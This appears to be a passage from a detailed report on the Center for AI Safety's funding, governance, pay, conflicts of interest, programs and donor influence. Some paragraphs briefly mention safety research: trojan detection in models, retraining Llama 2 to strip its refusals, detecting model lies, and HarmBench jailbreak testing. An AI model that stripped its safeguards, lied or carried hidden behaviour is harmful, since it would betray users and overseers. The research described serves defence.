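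The 2022 return makes a refund to FTX's estate the likelier explanation for the $5.26 million gap in CAIS's accounts, although no document confirms a refund. The other explanation was that CAIS had counted a pledge from Good Ventures as 2022 income and later moved it to 2023, but Intellispect lists $5.9 million in cash at the end of 2022 and no pledges. The cash was in accounts that paid no interest, which explains the tiny investment income. Good Ventures might have paid its first grant by December, but then CAIS's accountants would have had little reason to move it to the next year.

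### Four teams and a rule for choosing projects

The Center for AI Safety divided its staff into four teams on its *About us* page as of September 2025:

- Research does both conceptual and experimental work.
- Cloud and DevOps runs the compute cluster.
- Projects handles field-building, collaborations and advising.
- Operations looks after staff, tools and internal processes.

CAIS had no policy team, although advocacy is one of its three stated activities and a "policy lead" was its second-highest-paid employee in 2024. The policy lead had probably already left, and the Action Fund does some of the advocacy.

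CAIS's rule for choosing projects is to prioritize, pilot, evaluate, and then "scale" or "pivot". When CAIS evaluates a pilot, it compares the results with other projects and with its own forecast, so a project can do as well as expected and still lose its place to a better one. Scaling a project includes making it "efficient and repeatable", while pivoting means stopping it and trying something else.

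This works best for the Projects team's kind of work. In 2022, for example, CAIS helped run the Trojan Detection Competition, in which entrants looked for malicious behavior hidden in AI models. It drew more than 1,200 submissions from 70 teams. An organizer can count submissions within weeks and decide whether to hold the contest again, although the count does not show whether AI became safer. It is harder to see how CAIS could have piloted its statement on extinction risk.

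CAIS does not say on the page who makes the forecasts or who can end a project. Hendrycks was executive director and research director at the time, so he presumably had final authority over many of these decisions.

### What Hendrycks handed over

The 2022 return lists Hendrycks as full-time president and Zhang as unpaid treasurer, working five hours a week. By September 2025 Zhang had become managing director. A managing director usually runs an organization day to day, but CAIS does not describe Zhang's duties, so it is unclear how much he took over from Hendrycks.

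Josué Estrada joined as chief operating officer in 2025. He had held the same post at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organization of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, and before that at Salesforce.org, the charitable arm of the software company Salesforce. The Center for AI Safety asked him to guide its operations and organizational strategy and to lead a "new effort" to build long-term relationships with institutional donors and wealthy donors in technology.

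Hendrycks had probably stopped running operations earlier, since Cause IQ lists Bri Treece as chief operating officer before Estrada. The fundraising role was the bigger change, because CAIS had lost Open Philanthropy as a funder in 2023 and Tallinn's grants fell in 2025. An executive who had worked inside a large philanthropy would know how such donors make decisions.

In June 2026 Devin Kim took the new post of president. He had been an early employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where he led work on research infrastructure and tools for post-training, the later stage of training in which developers shape a model's behavior. Before that he was an engineer at Scale AI. Hendrycks said the appointment provided "the operational and technical leadership to match the scale of what we're building."

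According to the Center for AI Safety, Kim leads its research mission, its organizational strategy and its dealings with policymakers, national security officials and the AI industry. He is also meant to strengthen field-building. These duties cover most of what CAIS does, including research, which had been the part closest to Hendrycks's own career. The announcement calls Hendrycks "Executive Director" but omits the research title, which he may have given up.

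It is unclear how Kim and Estrada divide the work, because CAIS put first one and then the other in charge of organizational strategy and did not mention Estrada when it announced Kim. Hendrycks still seems to be in charge overall, since he is the executive director, who is normally a charity's chief executive. He has handed over much of the management, but there is no sign that he has given up the authority to make final decisions.

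### Executive pay

Hendrycks earned $119,465 from CAIS in 2022, or about $159,000 at a full-year rate if he was on the payroll for nine months. The highest pay at CAIS in 2023, presumably his, was $221,000, and Lucido puts the executive director's pay in 2024 at $321,000. His pay seems to have risen 45 percent in 2024, when CAIS's spending fell, though it was still less than 5 percent of that spending.

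The policy lead earned $213,000 in 2024, a project manager $164,000, and three research engineers between $144,000 and $192,000 each. Lucido also lists an unnamed "director" who earned $168,000 and may be Zhang. These are high salaries for a charity, but leading AI companies often pay researchers several times as much.

Krovi, who runs the Action Fund, received $293,975 in 2024, including benefits. This was almost as much as Hendrycks earned, though the Action Fund has a third of CAIS's budget. Siviq ranks the Action Fund's top pay above that of 95 percent of similar nonprofits.

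Under the Action Fund's policy, board members with no personal interest in the matter review and approve executives' pay. By the time of its 2024 return, its only voting directors were apparently Krovi and Hendrycks, so Hendrycks alone would have had to approve any raise for Krovi. The Action Fund says it negotiated Krovi's original contract at arm's length in 2023, before he had any influence over it and after comparing pay at similar organizations.

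### The board and its donor

CAIS's 2022 tax return lists three directors: Hendrycks, Zhang and Rune Kvist, who later co-founded a company that insures AI agents. Hendrycks and Zhang had founded CAIS, so together they could outvote Kvist, the only outsider.

The Singapore Conference on AI described Jaan Tallinn, who is not on that list, as a board member in 2023. He must therefore have joined that year, when he also made his first known grants to CAIS. It is unclear whether he still serves. Lucido's 2024 data include two unpaid people, probably outside directors, whose names are not in the summary.

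Charity law allows a major donor to sit on the board. A donor who does so may vote on the budget, help choose or dismiss the chief executive, argue for a favorite program, give money for a particular purpose, or stop giving. Under the instructions for Form 990, even a very large donation does not by itself prevent a director from counting as independent. The test mainly concerns money that directors or their families receive from the charity.

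But a donor-director has only one vote, however much he has given, and he cannot demand an unconditional gift back if the board decides against him. He must vote in the charity's interest. If the charity does business with him or with a company he controls, he should disclose his interest and leave the decision to the other directors. If it pays him more than his goods or services are worth, he must return the excess and pay a 25 percent tax on it. Charities report many loans, grants and business transactions with insiders on Schedule L of Form 990, as ProPublica notes.

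These rules mostly cover transactions, so they do not address the more obvious concern about Tallinn, which is that he has invested in Anthropic while CAIS argues for policies that would affect Anthropic and its competitors. His duty of loyalty forbids him to vote to protect his investment, but it would be very hard to prove that he had done so. He may also vote for a policy because he sincerely believes it is good for both CAIS and the world.

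Tallinn did not sit on the Action Fund's board in 2023 or 2024, although the Action Fund depended on his money much more than CAIS did. He supported both corporations publicly, appearing with Hendrycks in July 2024 on a panel at their formal launch in Washington, which more than 100 people attended, according to *AISN #45*, an issue of CAIS's newsletter. Anthony Barrett replaced Kelsey Lawler as treasurer on the Action Fund's board in December 2023, according to Intellispect.

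### Nick Beckstead's move from FTX to CAIS

Nick Beckstead has worked for two of CAIS's early funders and for CAIS itself. He writes in *About Me* (2025) that he joined Open Philanthropy in 2014, where he managed grants in areas including machine learning for AI safety. He was then chief executive of the FTX Future Fund and later policy lead at CAIS. By February 2025 he had left to found the Secure AI Project, which promotes AI safety legislation, including whistleblower protections. The group's return, signed by Beckstead in October 2025, lists him as its full-time, unpaid chief executive, according to Siviq.

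Beckstead does not give dates for his time at CAIS, but he was probably the policy lead who earned $213,000 there in 2024. If so, he was working for CAIS within about a year of the FTX estate's motion for records of payments from 2022. Some of those payments may have come from the fund he used to run.

There is no evidence that Beckstead's job at CAIS was a reward for his fund's support. In the summer of 2022 he could hardly have expected the fund to collapse that November and leave him looking for work, and few people had as much experience funding AI safety. He also left Open Philanthropy before CAIS existed, so he did not handle its grants to CAIS. His move does show that this circle of funders and grantees was small.

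### Hendrycks's ties to AI companies

Hendrycks has advised three AI companies while running CAIS.

| Company | Start of known role | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | July 2023 | $1 a year, no equity |
| Gray Swan | By July 2024 | Held equity until July 2024, then unpaid and without equity |
| Scale AI | November 2024 | $12 a year, no equity |

Peters and Roth (2023) reported the xAI role for The Verge in July 2023, in *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI*. Hendrycks told TIME that he raised competitive pressures when he first met Musk, and that Musk opposed trying to "win the extinction race." Hendrycks expected xAI to become a leading company anyway because of Musk's wealth, and thought he could do more good by helping to make its systems safe. He said he took $1 a year and no equity to avoid conflicts of interest.

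These terms remove the simplest financial motive, but an adviser may still value access to a powerful founder and hesitate to criticize him in public. Hendrycks's argument also depends on whether xAI took his advice, which outsiders cannot easily check.

Gray Swan caused Hendrycks more trouble because he did own part of it. The company, which makes tools for testing and securing AI models, launched publicly in July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California legislature. Within days, Gorrell (2024) argued in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* that Hendrycks could profit from a law his organization had helped write. The bill would have required developers to undergo safety audits, and Gray Swan's products seemed suited to supplying data for them. Gorrell also quoted the Action Fund's senior policy counsel as saying CAIS had set up the fund "partially" because Senator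 Wiener had contacted it.

On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. It called him an adviser, while Gorrell had called him a co-founder. The company said it took no position on SB 1047, was not and would not become an auditing company, and would not design its products to meet the bill's auditing requirements.

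That answers the charge that Gray Swan planned to sell audits, if the company kept its word. But a law that makes developers prove their models are safe increases demand for testing tools, whoever does the audits. Gray Swan's likely gain was limited, because few companies build models expensive enough for the bill to cover. The company said it wanted customers of every size.

The stronger criticism is that Hendrycks announced the sale only after the company's launch had drawn attention to his stake, although legislators had been considering the bill since February. The Action Fund's policy requires its directors to disclose conflicts when they join, but the public record does not show whether or when Hendrycks told the board about Gray Swan.

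The blogger Scott Alexander defended Hendrycks on Astral Codex Ten, writing that he had a reputation for being "incorruptible" and had given away about $20 million in AI company equity. If this was the Gray Swan stake and the figure is right, Hendrycks gave up nearly three times what CAIS spent in 2024. That would make it hard to believe that he backed the bill to get rich. But the value of shares in a young private company is uncertain, and Alexander supported the bill and was an evaluator in the 2024 funding round that recommended more than $1 million for CAIS.

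Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale AI that November, less than four months after the Gray Swan announcement. He told Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, that he and the company had been collaborating for a year on research and evaluating models. He said the job paid $12 a year, compared with $1 for his xAI role. Like his other advisory roles, it came with no equity.

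The joke is fair about his pay, but Scale could benefit from the arrangement without paying him much. Goldman suggested that Scale gained an adviser with connections throughout the industry and, because Hendrycks was close to Musk, perhaps another link to the incoming Trump administration. CAIS also worked with Scale on research, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, later wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks.

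The Singapore Conference on AI's *Dan HENDRYCKS* (2025) still listed Hendrycks as xAI's safety adviser in April 2025. In November 2026 he said he no longer advised AI companies. By then CAIS had a president who had worked at xAI and Scale, and its Frontier Security Institute had planned a joint program with Scale.

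## What the money paid for

CAIS's most expensive known program is a compute cluster that it lends to outside researchers. The cluster cost about $2.8 million in 2023, roughly a third of that year's spending. CAIS spent another $1.2 million on the rest of its field-building, which included courses, competitions, workshops and a fellowship for philosophers. Its best-known product, the statement on extinction risk, probably cost little besides staff time.

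### Spending by program

The two amounts come from Impala's summary of CAIS's 2023 tax return. No similar breakdown for 2024 has been found. CAIS spent $8.1 million in total in 2023, so about $4.1 million went to other things, which must have included its own research, advocacy, management and fundraising. Charities are supposed to describe their three largest programs on Form 990 and give the cost of each, but Impala lists only two. The missing one is probably CAIS's own research.

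### The compute cluster

In February 2023 CAIS opened a cluster on Oracle's cloud with 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI experiments. CAIS offered AI safety researchers free use of it, with staff to help them.

The cluster has since shrunk by more than two-thirds. *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* lists 80 GPUs, in ten servers of eight. CAIS does not seem to have explained when or why it gave up the rest. The A100 dates from 2020, and leading models have grown a great deal since, so 80 of these chips are now enough for a smaller share of the experiments safety researchers might want to run.

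Because users pay nothing, CAIS has to ration the cluster in other ways. Under its *CAIS Compute Cluster Policies*, a lead researcher proposes a project and CAIS staff decide whether to approve it. The lead researcher can add up to four collaborators, or more with permission. An approved project may use any number of GPUs for any number of hours, but the scheduling software gives large jobs lower priority, and jobs longer than 48 hours need special permission. Access lasts up to eight months at a time. CAIS reviews projects in February, June and October, just after the deadlines of three major machine learning conferences, and considers a team's past output when deciding on renewals.

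A cash grant of the same value would give CAIS less control over the research. CAIS does not allow projects that improve AI's general capabilities, or that make AI safer only by making it more capable. This rule follows from the complaint in *Pragmatic AI Safety* that some safety research was really capabilities research. CAIS is most interested in defenses against attacks on language models and in understanding how models work. But its list of supported papers also includes one on detecting Android malware, so its staff seem to have interpreted "safety" fairly broadly.

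The Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) form *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* was mainly for professors. At one point CAIS accepted no applications, and at another it took new outside users only if they had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organization of Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy.

By November 2023, about 200 people had used the cluster for 63 projects and produced 32 papers, according to *AISN #28* (2023), the Center for AI Safety's review of the year. That year's cost averaged about $44,000 per project. By the end of 2024, the Center for AI Safety counted about 350 researchers and 109 papers, with more than 4,000 citations. The cluster therefore supported 77 new papers in 2024, more than twice as many as in its first year, although many probably relied on computing from 2023.

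CAIS also surveyed the labs that used the cluster. Of those that answered, 70 percent said their project would not have been possible at its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30 percent said the cluster had significantly sped up their work. CAIS did not publish the number of replies, and labs had a reason to answer favorably, since they needed CAIS to renew their access.

Several of the papers tested how easily AI safeguards fail. One team spent a few hundred dollars to retrain Meta's Llama 2 model until it refused fewer than 1 percent of harmful instructions. Other researchers built a lie detector that asks a language model unrelated follow-up questions after a suspected lie. CAIS's own staff also used the cluster, and Hendrycks co-wrote several of the papers on the list, so the $2.8 million supported CAIS's research as well as that of outsiders.

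No donor has publicly said it paid for the cluster. In 2023 the money probably came from general support, most of which Open Philanthropy had provided. Schmidt Sciences may have contributed later, which would explain why its grantees received special access. But CAIS may have given them access because it trusted Schmidt Sciences to choose good researchers.

### Fellowships, prizes and courses

The Philosophy Fellowship was the main program that Open Philanthropy supported with a project grant to CAIS. A dozen academic philosophers spent seven months on AI safety in 2023. They wrote 21 papers on subjects such as power-seeking AI and the moral status of AI agents. They also started two books, three conference workshops and a special issue of a philosophy journal, which received more than 30 submissions.

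Open Philanthropy's $1,433,000 grant also covered a workshop and the NeurIPS prizes, so the fellowship cost Open Philanthropy at most about $119,000 per fellow. The grant was larger than CAIS's 2023 field-building budget outside the cluster, so the fellowship must have taken up most of that budget, unless CAIS recorded some of the costs elsewhere or did not spend the whole grant.

CAIS does not seem to have run the fellowship again after the grant. Its newer AI and Society Fellowship is a three-month program on how institutions and policies could help societies respond to advanced AI. CAIS has not named a funder for it.

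For NeurIPS 2022, CAIS budgeted awards of $50,000 for the Trojan Detection Competition and $100,000 for a safety workshop that drew more than 140 papers. Open Philanthropy's grant probably paid for both. CAIS helped run the competition again in 2023, with a new track on finding weaknesses in large language models, and it received more than 3,400 submissions, almost three times as many as in 2022.

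CAIS held another NeurIPS workshop in December 2024, on the safety of AI agents, but received only 51 papers. The narrower topic may explain the drop. CAIS also didn't mention any prizes for this workshop, so researchers may have had less reason to submit.

Schmidt Sciences supported SafeBench, CAIS's largest known prize competition, which rewarded new ways to measure AI safety. It offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000, for a total of $250,000. By the end of 2024, 120 researchers had registered. Grantable lists no grant from Schmidt Sciences, so this money may be a small part of the 2024 CAIS income that has no named donor.

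CAIS's courses have changed more than its competitions. Its first course, ML Safety Scholars, used FTX money to pay undergraduates to study over the summer of 2022. CAIS later put the cost at $330,000, or about $5,200 for each of the 63 graduates, and did not run the course again.

CAIS itself may not have paid the students. The charity spent only about $335,000 in 2022 on everything except staff and rent, and Cause IQ's summary of its activities that year includes the workshop, the competition and the fellowship but not the course. Another organization may have received FTX's grant for the course and paid the stipends.

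In 2023 CAIS taught much of the same material in an online course called Introduction to ML Safety. CAIS reported about 100 participants in its review of the year, but Impala's summary of the tax return gives 291. The larger number may include people who took earlier versions or did not finish.

CAIS then turned to readers without a technical background. It published the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* with Taylor & Francis in December 2024 and taught an online course based on it to 240 people that year. CAIS now says that the course trains more than 1,000 "future AI safety leaders". It has also produced an introductory course with the online education company Coursera. For the same money, an online course can reach many more people than a paid summer program, but fewer of them are likely to become researchers.

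### How CAIS estimated the value of its programs

In July 2023 CAIS published cost-effectiveness models that it had commissioned to help it choose between field-building programs. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), which is a year of full-time research done now by a scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Research done later counts for less.

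For each participant, the models calculate:

QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × k(t) dt

Here *s* is the value of the person's job relative to a research scientist's, and *a* is the person's ability relative to the average. The integral covers the next 60 years and, for each moment, multiplies the share of a working year spent on research (*h*), the relevance of the topic (*r*), productivity relative to the person's peak (*p*), the discount for later work (*d*) and the chance that the person is still in AI (*k*). The program's benefit is the total for all participants minus what they would have produced without it.

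Suppose a $100,000 program persuades 100 average scientists to move 1 percent of their research from irrelevant topics to adversarial robustness for 60 years. Before discounting, each scientist adds 0.6 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), so the program produces 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million.

The results depend heavily on a few assumptions. A professor counts as ten scientists, while an engineer or a PhD student counts as a tenth of one. Research is assumed to lose 20 percent of its value for each year of delay, because a new field can grow quickly and early work can influence all later work. At that rate, one year of research today is worth six years of research eight years from now. Research on trojans, or hidden malicious behavior in AI models, counts as ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness.

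The table lists the main results. Two rows are comparisons in which a donor simply pays a very able researcher to work on trojans.

| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
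| *One scientist for a year* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| *One PhD student for five years* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

CAIS's own first course thus did worse in the models than paying a single PhD student. CAIS assumed that the course would change the students' later research only slightly, and most of that research was years away. The Atlas Fellowship, a program for high school students that CAIS did not run, came last because it cost so much per student. CAIS had not discussed its assumptions with the main organizers of Atlas.

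The estimate for the social event is hard to believe. A reader who examined the code calculated that each guest would add about half a QARY, which they found surprising for a single event. The organizers' rough count of guests included anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. The reader also noticed that one part of the calculation seemed to assume 400 guests and another about 312. Even if the estimate were right, CAIS could not spend much money this way, because the benefit of a $5,200 party would not grow in proportion to its budget.

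The inputs are a more general problem. CAIS acknowledged that most were quick guesses, which it then adjusted for consistency. It also found that reasonable disagreement about the relevance of research topics could change a program's value a thousandfold. The relevance scores largely reflected CAIS's own opinions, so a program that moved people toward topics CAIS liked would score well almost by definition.

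Another reader asked which inputs came from data and which from CAIS's own views, and whether CAIS still used the models. No public answer is known.

Holton, who evaluated the training program AI Safety Camp, used a simpler method. If a new researcher costs $30,000 to train and does ten quality-adjusted years of work, $1 million buys about 333 QARYs. This is close to CAIS's estimate for undergraduate stipends, but it is weak support because Holton simply assumed the ten years.

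The published estimates also leave out the compute cluster and the Philosophy Fellowship, which together accounted for most of CAIS's known field-building costs, so they are little help in judging whether CAIS spent that money well. They assign no value to work by politicians or lobbyists either, so they could not include most of the benefit of CAIS's best-known project.

### The statement on extinction risk

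CAIS's statement of 30 May 2023 was a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority". According to holo.mg's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, Hendrycks told the New York Times that it was short so experts who disagreed on the details could all sign.

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers initially signed the statement, and CAIS now counts over 700 signatories. They include Bill Gates as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in machine learning. A longer statement could have recommended specific government policies, but it would probably have lost some of the company executives whose signatures made this one newsworthy.

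CAIS has not published the cost of the statement. No known grant was specifically for it, so CAIS presumably paid for the staff time out of general support. Open Philanthropy had recommended $9.2 million of such support by then, but this does not show that Open Philanthropy chose or approved the project.

The New York Times covered the statement on its front page. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded that his government was looking "very carefully" at the issue. Reporters asked the White House press secretary about the statement, and the president of the European Commission quoted it in full in her State of the Union address.

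The Center for AI Safety goes further, claiming that the statement "significantly affected the thinking" of top leaders in the United States and Britain and made extinction risk an acceptable subject of public debate. Politicians and major newspapers did discuss the idea seriously, which supports the claim about public debate. The effect on leaders is harder to establish because they were already paying attention. Three weeks before the statement, the center's own newsletter reported that the White House had met with AI companies and that Hinton had begun to speak publicly about the dangers.

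CAIS also used its reputation to influence budgets much larger than its own. It says it helped start and advised a $20 million fund for AI safety research at the National Science Foundation, a US government agency. The fund is larger than CAIS's total spending from 2022 to 2024. CAIS does not explain how large its role was.

### Research from 2024 to 2026

CAIS's own research is harder to connect to particular donors than its field-building. The best match is the $190,000 that Manifold for Charity gave in 2024 for "Removing Hazardous Knowledge from AIs". That year CAIS published a test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that measures whether a model has knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. It also developed safeguards for models that anyone can download, meant to be hard for a malicious user to remove through further training.

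The OpenAI Foundation also gave CAIS $333,333 in 2024 for safety research, with no more specific purpose. CAIS published several other safety papers that year. In one, it argued that many supposed tests of AI safety mainly measure how capable a model is. In another, it introduced HarmBench, a standard way to test whether models resist harmful requests. The American and British AI safety institutes used HarmBench to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

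In August 2024, 20 people, including 14 professors who specialize in hardware security, met at a CAIS workshop to discuss how to secure and govern AI chips. The topic fits two of the grants CAIS received in 2024, $300,000 from Tallinn for research relevant to export controls and a smaller grant from a funding round on chip governance. CAIS has not said whether either grant paid for the workshop.

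Much of CAIS's later research measures what AI systems can do. Humanity's Last Exam, which CAIS created with Scale AI, is a set of very difficult questions from experts in many fields. More than 1,200 people had contributed by the end of 2024. In results published in early 2025, the best model scored 8 percent on the full set. Later models have scored far higher. CAIS and Scale have since released a refined version with 1,000 questions.

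In October 2025, CAIS and Scale also produced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much remote work AI can automate. Scale's staff helped write the papers on both projects, so the company presumably bore some of the cost. Longterm Wiki's summary of CAIS's research lists other recent tests of honesty, moral reasoning and knowledge of virology.

In April 2026 CAIS published a paper on AI wellbeing. It found that language models behave as though some experiences are good for them and others bad, although this does not show that they are conscious. The Center for AI Safety's *Work overview* describes several independent measures of this pattern, which agree more closely as models get larger. Creative work and kindness raised the models' scores, while insults and attempts to break their safeguards lowered them. The researchers also designed inputs called "euphorics" that raised the scores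 without making the models less capable, and warned other researchers against using the same method to lower them.

CAIS's next technical paper, from May 2026, was about reducing political manipulation by AI models. It used consistency training, which generally means training a model to respond the same way to requests that differ only in irrelevant details. Devin Kim co-authored both papers, so he was already working with CAIS before it announced him as president in June.

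CAIS has also continued its conceptual work. In June 2026, Hendrycks published an essay on ethics for a future shared by humans and AI, and he has written with colleagues about deterrence between countries developing advanced AI. CAIS publishes AI Frontiers, an online magazine of essays on AI and its consequences. No donor has publicly said it paid for the magazine or for the research on wellbeing and political manipulation.

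## Whether donors shaped CAIS's priorities

CAIS's programs have often matched its donors' interests. Donors may have picked a group that already shared their views, or they may have steered CAIS through conditions on their grants or its hope of renewal. CAIS's leaders may also have set their own priorities and then looked for donors who agreed with them. The dates suggest that the leaders chose CAIS's advocacy themselves, while donors had more influence over which field-building programs it could afford.

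### Three claims and what they predict

These claims appear in the table as selection, steering and leadership. Each implies a different order of events and different behavior when CAIS and a donor disagree.

| Claim | Expected order | If CAIS and a donor disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | CAIS holds a view, then a donor who shares it gives money | The donor leaves, and CAIS keeps its view |
| Steering | A donor wants something, then CAIS changes | CAIS gives way or keeps quiet |
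| Leadership | CAIS changes course, then new donors appear | CAIS accepts the loss and looks elsewhere |

Selection and leadership are hard to tell apart while CAIS's views stay the same, because under both claims CAIS held its views before it got the money. The two claims differ when CAIS does something new, because selection explains why a donor began to give but not why CAIS later changed. Each of the three claims could also be true of a different donor or program.

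Donor influence is hardest to test when it works through a charity's hope that its grant will be renewed. A charity that quietly avoids a subject to please a donor leaves no document showing that it did so. The most useful evidence is therefore what CAIS did when a donor was likely to object.

### The order of events

CAIS's founders had a plan before they had a large donor. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, which Woodside and Hendrycks began in May 2022, argued for safety research that ordinary machine learning researchers could do. CAIS's courses, competitions and compute cluster all fit that argument. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CAIS six months after *Pragmatic AI Safety* began. FTX money arrived in time for the first summer course, but the founders say their approach was already several years old by then.

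Open Philanthropy had also paid for some of Hendrycks's research before he founded CAIS. Early funding could influence what researchers come to believe, but the simpler explanation is that Open Philanthropy selected a promising researcher who already worked on problems it cared about.

The turn to advocacy is a better test of donor influence because CAIS's priorities did change. CAIS published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023, and the Action Fund formed in July. Open Philanthropy awarded its exit grant in October, so its exit did not start the turn to advocacy.

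A funder can warn a charity that it is leaving well before the award date, so CAIS may have known that Open Philanthropy was leaving when the Action Fund formed. CAIS is much less likely to have known in May, a month after Open Philanthropy recommended $4 million in general support. By then Open Philanthropy had recommended $10.6 million for CAIS in about six months. CAIS therefore did its boldest advocacy up to that point when it depended on Open Philanthropy most. Either Open Philanthropy did not object, or CAIS was willing to risk losing its largest funder.

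Tallinn is more likely to have steered CAIS. He joined its board in 2023 and could have argued there for a lobbying arm before he gave it anything. His $600,000 was also 83 percent of the Action Fund's income that year. There is no evidence that he proposed the Action Fund or chose its bills, and his grants to it were for general support. But the Action Fund grew when he gave it more and seems to have shrunk when he gave it less, so he may have determined how much lobbying it did even if he never mentioned policy.

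### Programs that depended on a grant

Donors have more direct control over grants for named projects. In 2023 and 2024, CAIS received about $2.3 million in grants with a known purpose, or about 9 percent of its income. The true share may be higher, because more than a third of the income has no named donor. More than half of the $2.3 million came from Open Philanthropy's grant for the Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS prizes.

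Even the Philosophy Fellowship does not look like a donor's idea. CAIS's summary of its 2022 activities listed the fellowship, along with the NeurIPS workshop and competition, but Open Philanthropy did not award its grant until February 2023. CAIS seems to have designed and started these programs before it had a firm funding commitment for them. Open Philanthropy's grant allowed the fellowship to be as large as it was, and the program apparently ended when the money ran out.

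If Open Philanthropy had been steering CAIS toward field-building, CAIS would likely have cut that work back after the funder's exit. Total spending fell by about $970,000 in 2024, and the end of the fellowship alone could explain most of that. CAIS later shrank its compute cluster too, possibly for reasons unrelated to the exit.

But the cluster supported more than twice as many new papers in 2024 as in 2023. That year CAIS also launched a prize competition, funded by Schmidt Sciences, and taught a new online course. So CAIS probably spent less on field-building after the exit while reaching more people. It moved toward programs that were cheap or had their own sponsor, as a charity with a smaller budget would. CAIS kept field-building going, so its leaders presumably believed in the work.

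### The case against the donors

In October 2023, the month of the exit grant, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through another nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics worried that the fellows would focus lawmakers on speculative catastrophes and steer them toward rules, such as licenses for the most powerful models, that could protect the leading AI companies from competition.

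The funder's personal ties to those companies made this more worrying. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

Donors can distort a debate as much by choosing which groups to fund as by telling groups what to say. Suppose ten groups want to advise Congress on AI. Five worry mainly about extinction and five about discrimination, fraud or lost jobs. If a rich donor funds only the first five, lawmakers will mostly hear about extinction, even though no group has changed its mind. Critics can make this complaint about CAIS's funding without showing that anyone gave CAIS an order, so it isn't answered by dates showing that CAIS did not take instructions.

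CAIS's donors paid for computing for professors, a fellowship for philosophers, courses for students and lobbyists in Washington. Each program could be worthwhile by itself, but together they gave one view of AI's dangers more researchers and more access to lawmakers.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has made a similar criticism of Anthropic. She says that since its first safety policy, the company has focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from present systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Her argument would also apply to charities that rank risks in the same way.

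Hendrycks answered the charge when CAIS published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. He wrote on Twitter that society could manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless either to address only present harms or to ignore them. The statement also acknowledges that people were already discussing many "important and urgent risks from AI." CAIS said it wrote the statement because it was difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones.

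In experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made participants worry more about catastrophe without making them worry less about immediate harms. This weakens the claim that CAIS's statement distracted the public. The experiments do not show whether concern about existential risk diverts donors' limited money or congressional staff's limited time from immediate harms.

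The debate about funding has since shifted from Facebook money to AI money. In an article on Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), The Next Web argued that independent scrutiny of AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations." If AI shares fall, donors will have less to spend on checking AI systems, perhaps just when checks matter most. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, denied that his organization was an Anthropic foundation. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he also said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves."

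Berger's reply is reasonable but limited. Most of the roughly $7 billion his organization has directed came from Facebook shares, and the organization can fund critics of the companies its future donors work for. The better test will be whether it does so once those donors provide much of its money.

### Hendrycks's criticism of effective altruist thinking

By 2026 Hendrycks was publicly attacking ideas common among CAIS's early donors. That September, *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) warned that utilitarians at AI companies "imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs" and might risk human extinction to create one. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, CAIS's online magazine, which listed effective altruism, longtermism and Anthropic among its topics.

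Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, whoever experiences it. If AI systems can have good experiences, and companies can run them in enormous numbers, most of the wellbeing in a possible future might belong to AIs. Suppose a safe human future is worth 1 unit and a universe of happy AIs without humans is worth 1,000. A gamble with a 1 percent chance of the AI universe and a 99 percent chance of nothing is worth 10 units on average. Someone who cares only about expected wellbeing would choose the gamble over the safe human future, even though humans die out whether it succeeds or fails.

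The same theory can also support caution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that utilitarians should care much more about avoiding extinction than about speed, because a delay does far less harm than losing such a large future. Many effective altruists also reject pure utilitarianism. The danger Hendrycks describes therefore depends on how people at AI companies reason and whether they think they can wait.

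Hendrycks still shares some views with effective altruists. CAIS chooses projects by expected impact, and it published research on AI wellbeing a few months before the essay. He disagrees with people who would trade human survival for AI wellbeing.

He published this criticism only after Open Philanthropy had stopped funding CAIS, which could be evidence of steering. But he waited almost three years after the exit grant, which suggests that fear of losing the money was not all that had kept him quiet. AI companies had also become far more powerful by 2026, so he had new reasons to worry about their employees' moral views.

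### The MisAnthropic Statement

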